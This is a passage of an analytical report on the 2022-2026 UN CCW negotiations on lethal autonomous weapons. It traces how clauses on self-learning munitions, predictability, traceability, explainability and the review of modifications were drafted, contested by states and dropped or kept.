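The ICRC's demand that people be able to explain a weapon's effects goes further beyond settled law. The ICRC's reason is accountability, since investigators who cannot say why a weapon struck a particular person will find it hard to hold anyone responsible. Lawyers disagree about whether existing rules require such an explanation. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, a US military law centre, lists ten questions, the first of which is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. States also carry out their legal reviews in secret and by their own methods, so two governments could reach opposite answers without either finding out.

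In *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, Acheson (2023) accused some governments of circular reasoning for maintaining both that existing law is enough and that it contains no inherent prohibition on autonomous weapons because it does not mention them. The two claims are compatible, since general rules can govern a weapon without banning it by name. But a government that makes only these two claims has not said which learning weapons it thinks the law forbids.

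Opponents can reply that a new rule would lead to the same disagreement, because states that differ over when a weapon's effects "cannot be limited" will also differ over what "sufficiently" means. This is a fair criticism of the ICRC's sentence alone. It is weaker against a treaty with detailed requirements, such as a duty to test again whenever the weights change, because nobody can confidently derive such requirements from Article 51.

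The objection with the highest stakes is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons to distinguish military targets from civilians better than humans can and to improve compliance with the law. The six states included the idea in Article 5 of their draft, under which commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution. If the enemy is jamming the radio link and no person can approve the munition's dive, the alternative may be to fire forty unguided shells at the same crossroads.

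The ICRC replied in 2021 that autonomous weapons make attacks less precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit, where and when. It also objected to comparing machines with humans. It argued that people use both kinds of weapon, so the fair comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who leave the choice to a sensor and software. Armies could still use the technology to aim better. This argument is convincing in most conditions, because the same classifier can mark a tank on a screen for an officer to decide whether to attack. Jamming removes that option, and the ICRC itself listed jammed communications among the military reasons for autonomy. Its unqualified claim that autonomy reduces precision therefore looks too strong, at least when the alternative is unguided shelling.

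But the argument from precision needs evidence that the munition will do less harm than the shells in the conditions where it is used, and that evidence is a prediction of the munition's effects. A state with that evidence would meet most of the requirements of a ban on unpredictable weapons, although an opaque classifier might still fail the requirement for an explanation. If the munition has changed its own weights since its last test, the state has much weaker grounds for claiming that the munition is precise.

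### The GGE reports of 2022 and 2023

Little of this reached the reports, which the GGE adopts by consensus. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists the options before delegations, from legally binding instruments to no further legal measures. Delegations agreed that states and the people who plan attacks must comply with IHL, and that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those involving autonomous weapons. They adopted no conclusion on predictability or self-learning.

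The next year's chair, Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, tried to go further. Under his draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), states would not deploy or use these weapons if their effects in attacks "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This came close to the six states' phrase and applied to use as well as development. Damico also wanted measures to ensure that a system is "sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable and explainable, and traceable". Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what data, versions and steps led to a system's behaviour. It matters most for a weapon that learns, because the version that caused a mistake may no longer exist when someone investigates.

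None of that wording survived the final week in May. According to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), the main conclusion was that such weapons "must not be used if they are incapable of being used" consistently with IHL. Article 36 called this circular. The ICRC said the sentence "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". It objected that the prohibition applies only to use and does not indicate which weapons would fail this test. It also recorded that most delegations had supported the deleted requirements for predictability and traceability.

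The GGE on LAWS did agree on more practical measures in its adopted report (French edition: *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes*, 2023). Delegations concluded that states need to retain control over these weapons to comply with the law. Where necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operation, and should train operators. The ICRC considered these limits important but noted that military practice already generally reflected them. The limits do not address opacity or learning in the field.

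It is hard to tell who was responsible for the cuts because the last negotiations were private. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* records that the chair sent out campaigners and the ICRC at Russia's request, despite many states' objections, and that the meeting went on until one in the morning. Article 36 blamed Russia and the United States for stalling. In November 2023 the treaty's parties gave the GGE a new mandate for 2024 and 2025 to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That mandate led to the rolling text, which contains its own prohibition.

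## Drafting the machine learning and predictability clauses, 2024 to 2026

Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026. He collected possible elements of an instrument in a single document, the rolling text, and revised it as delegations reacted. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. Two more followed on 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, according to UNODA (2026). In den Bosch then moved the elements into a draft final report, which he circulated on 7 July and revised on 3 September. The GGE adopted the report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September.

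In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of December covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. Learning is not a criterion, so a loitering munition counts as a LAWS whether its classifier is frozen or keeps learning. China's "evolution" no longer appears in the definition. Shortly before the GGE adopted its report, In den Bosch said for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class, such as armoured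 vehicles, falls within it. His remarks are in a United Nations transcript of 4 September. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so it is a better guide to his position than to his exact words.

### The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate

The December text prohibits states from using a LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". "Limited", the word used in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, replaces "controlled" from the 2023 chair's draft. The change ties the ban more closely to existing law, which makes it easier for opponents to argue that the ban adds nothing.

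The ban applies to the circumstances of use, so it does not rule out self-learning as such. Suppose a munition has been adjusting its weights for three weeks and nobody has tested the current version. Its commander may still be able to anticipate what it will hit in a valley that holds only a tank unit, but has much less basis for doing so over a town. The ban sets no threshold of its own for how much a commander must know and leaves that to IHL, which is least clear when nobody knows the failure rate.

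On 1 September, Singapore and the ICRC made statements that help interpret "anticipated", although both were discussing the neighbouring paragraphs on human control (United Nations, 2026, transcript). Singapore argued that the law concerns a weapon's expected effects and does not require perfect prediction. The ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Both statements suggest that an army could offset some uncertainty about the munition's current model weights by confining it to a small area for a short time. How much uncertainty these limits can offset depends on what else is in the area.

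Two days later Russia proposed adding the risk language from paragraph 23(a) of the 2019 report to the ban. This has some merit for learning weapons, because the ban covers only use, while the 2019 language also applies at the design stage, when engineers decide whether the weights can change in the field. But it would still set no limit on the risk a state may accept. Russia also wanted to delete a separate paragraph requiring states to take all the prohibitions and measures into account from the design stage. Brazil defended that paragraph and called design the most critical phase. South Korea suggested replacing it with the 2019 language.

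Russia also wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used" in the bans. Norway, Switzerland and several others objected that "prohibited" better reflected the two-tier approach, though Norway conceded that the two phrases meant more or less the same. The United States had technical objections to the ban on unanticipated effects and thought it overlapped with other paragraphs. In den Bosch set the paragraph aside that afternoon without agreement (United Nations, 2026).

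That morning he had already removed a related paragraph, which told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. According to the session transcript (United Nations, 2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Germany, Ireland and Chile were among those that regretted the removal. Without the paragraph, the elements do not expressly prohibit building or storing a munition that learns without limits, even if no army could lawfully use it.

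### Mission parameters and real-time learning

Machine learning appears by name only once in the December text, in a list of measures for human judgement and control. Under one measure, states should make sure that a weapon cannot make significant changes to its own mission parameters unless a human intervenes, and the measure expressly covers changes that come about through "real-time machine learning".

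Mission parameters are the limits set for a particular use, such as target types, area and duration. If an officer sends the munition to attack armoured vehicles in one valley for an hour, it must not learn to search the next valley or attack fuel trucks. The case is harder if the weights shift during the flight and tractors with long booms begin to score above 0.95. The target type is still "armoured vehicle", so the munition has modified the parameter only if the parameter is the range of things it will actually attack, rather than the label the officer chose.

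The second reading is better, because a limit on target types protects nobody if the weapon can change what counts as that type. The December text does not settle which reading applies. The ICRC argued in 2019 that learning systems were more likely to perform their own task badly than to take on a different one. If so, most real failures would fall in this disputed area. An army could comply under either reading by freezing the weights before launch. It could probably also let the munition learn between flights if an engineer approved each update, although the clause does not specify what the engineer must check.

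Delegations also disagreed about whether states would have to apply every measure on the list. The ICRC said all were required, with details that vary from case to case. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as cumulative. On that view, a state could let the munition learn in flight and rely on a small search area instead. Stop Killer Robots feared that the 3 September draft could be read as letting states choose among the measures.

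The clause was still in the text on the evening of 4 September. Türkiye then stated for the record that it understood the clause not to preclude autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has already authorised. That reading would allow the system to learn a safer route to the valley. Much would also depend on how broadly the officer had drawn the parameters, because an authorisation to attack "hostile vehicles" leaves a learning system far more room than one to attack a particular model of tank. Türkiye's interpretation does not bind the other parties.

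### Reviewing later modifications

Under the December text, states should review any development or modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds, chooses and attacks its targets, or on its expected effects. This closes a gap in the GGE's 2018 rule, which covered only changes to a weapon's use.

The text is less clear on whether a "modification" includes a change that the system makes to itself. The natural reading is that it does, since the wording does not limit who or what can make the change. On that reading, the state would have to stop the munition and review it whenever learning had a significant impact, which in practice would rule out unlimited learning during flight.

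Small changes can also add up. Suppose a state counts an update as significant if it changes more than 1 per cent of the labels on a fixed set of test pictures, and the munition's nightly updates each change 0.2 per cent. No single update would need a review, but after 30 nights up to 6 per cent of the labels could differ from those the lawyers relied on. The state could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it reviewed, rather than with the previous night's, but the December text contains no instruction to do so.

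On 2 September the United Kingdom proposed "material" as the threshold because legal reviewers are more familiar with that standard. The next day's draft used the word throughout. Ukraine called the clause an important safeguard, distinct from the review of new weapons. Utrecht University, which also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, wanted to insert "continued" before "compliance" to emphasise that reviews go on throughout a weapon's life.

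On 3 September the United States said that it could not accept the clause, and Russia called it redundant and asked for it to be deleted. Without the clause, a state would still have any existing legal duty to review modified weapons, but the elements would not specify which changes require a review. That gap is most serious for software, because engineers can change what a munition attacks without altering anything an inspector could see.

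Brazil recalled an earlier American suggestion as a possible compromise, which was to refer to substantial changes in the circumstances where a weapon can lawfully be used. This works for a deliberate upgrade, such as a new sensor for night attacks, but less well for a learning munition. The state would have to test the munition's new weights to find out whether the lawful circumstances had changed, and that testing is much of the review. The United Kingdom made the more technical objection that the draft suggested lawyers review the modification on its own, when they should ask whether the modified weapon can still be used lawfully.

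The final evening's text still included legal reviews, judging by Türkiye's declaration that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations, but the transcripts do not show what happened to the clause on modifications.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The December text did not contain any of these four words. Under it, states should instead make sure, through testing and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. At an online consultation in January, participants pointed out that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

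By July, all four concepts were in the draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, treated them as essential. It argued that, together with the ban on unanticipated effects, they put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC urged states to keep the July elements as a baseline and start negotiating a binding instrument in 2027.

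It also proposed adding a ban on LAWS that target people and a rule limiting LAWS to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. Earlier versions of the rolling text had contained the second restriction. Neither addition mentions learning, but the second fits the limits of an image classifier, which can learn to recognise a tank but cannot tell from the outside of a bus whether the soldiers who were using it yesterday have gone.

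The July draft called for targeting functions that were "adequately predictable and reliable". By 2 September the draft no longer included "adequately", and Australia, France, Singapore and Japan wanted to restore it or use "sufficiently" instead. Australia argued that day that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law (United Nations, 2026). The 3 September draft restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". Türkiye objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system, or for any complex system.

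Türkiye was right about the literal wording. Even with a frozen classifier, the operator cannot foresee which images it will get wrong, so an unqualified requirement would exclude nearly every weapon that uses machine learning. Governments would probably interpret it so narrowly that it meant little. Pakistan wanted to keep the requirement but was open to a qualifier. Adding "adequately" makes the requirement usable, but leaves each state to decide what is adequate unless states adopt something like Australia's test. A munition that keeps learning would pass that test only if its commander had results recent enough to apply to its current weights.

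**"Traceable" and "explainable".** The United Kingdom suggested keeping only "explainable", because it considered the two concepts closely related. But a weapon that learns can be traceable without being explainable. Suppose a munition mistakes a tractor for a target. If it saved its weights, investigators can run its last picture through them and get the same score of 0.97 for the tractor. They will then know which version of the model made the mistake, but they may still not know why.

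Traceability is also easier. A small network with 5 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 megabytes. Saving a copy every minute for an hour takes 600 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, though the pictures the network learned from would need more space. The explosion would destroy the card, so the munition would have to transmit at least its final weights and last picture before impact, and jamming could prevent that. A state could avoid most of the problem by freezing the weights and keeping a copy at base.

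In den Bosch's 3 September draft kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", the opposite of what the United Kingdom had suggested. Chile recorded its concern about the removal, and Peru, Pakistan and Austria regretted it. Stop Killer Robots saw no reason for it, saying that explainability had always been among the measures for ensuring that people understand these systems.

The significance of the deletion depends on what the word would have meant. If it had required a reason for each output, it might have excluded most opaque classifiers, whether frozen or still learning. Nottingham University, which wanted the word restored, offered a less demanding definition, which was understanding a system's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. A thoroughly tested but opaque network could arguably meet that definition. Nottingham's definition of predictability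 was also limited to foreseeable conditions, so it left out the unforeseen ones that Sharkey had warned about in 2014.

Utrecht University argued on 2 September that the other clauses already contained most of the substance of the disputed clause. It said the ban on unanticipated effects covered predictability, the provisions on testing and bias covered reliability, and the duty to make sure that people understand the weapon covered explainability. Traceability was the least represented, so the university proposed that states keep operational logs, under the paragraph on investigating incidents. States could then remove the disputed clause without losing its content.

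This argument is persuasive for reliability but less so for the rest. The ban applies to use, whereas a predictability requirement would also guide the engineers who decide whether a weapon learns. Knowing a weapon's capabilities and limitations is different from knowing why it chose the tractor. The paragraph where Utrecht wanted to put the logs also changed overnight. The 3 September draft removed its references to investigation and reporting because In den Bosch did not want to dictate internal matters to states. This made the word "traceable" more important than Utrecht had assumed.

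The United States and Israel nevertheless asked to delete the whole predictability clause that afternoon. Israel objected especially to "traceable", saying that the standard and its relation to IHL were unclear. The United States was willing to keep working on the concepts but expected this to take much more effort, and it wanted them linked more clearly to compliance with IHL. Switzerland asked how a state that could not predict a weapon's effects could comply with the law, for instance when estimating collateral damage. Pakistan argued that accountability depends on traceability. In den Bosch set this clause aside too.

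The clause on biased data caused less trouble. The December text called on states to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including in data sets. On 3 September delegations debated whether to write "as feasible" instead, and In den Bosch used neither phrase because "should" already made the paragraph non-binding. For a munition that learns in flight, this change matters less than whether "data sets" includes the pictures it collects there, some of which the enemy may have staged. Engineers can inspect a training set before deployment, but they would have no time to check pictures that the munition learns from within seconds.

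### Adoption and the Review Conference

The final negotiations continued in informal meetings. Türkiye's paragraph references on 4 September show that at least two paragraphs had been removed or merged with others since the previous morning. They also suggest that "must" had replaced "prohibited" in some of the bans, as Russia wanted. It is unclear from the transcripts what happened to the predictability clause, so a clause's presence in the 3 September draft does not prove that states adopted it.

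The GGE adopted the report by consensus that night. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) has the question "Consensus Without Agreement?" in its subtitle. Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and it opposed using them as a step towards a binding instrument. Many other delegations saw them as the starting point for such an instrument.

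The 3 September draft recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol that would build on the elements (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold also reported in the second article that 163 countries had voted for a resolution on 29 October, and took the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

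The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and did not agree to negotiate a protocol. It decided that the GGE would keep drafting until 2028 and left the group to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The elements remain non-binding while the GGE works on them. Because the group decides by consensus, either country can keep blocking a clause on modifications, and supporters of a predictability requirement can refuse a text without one.
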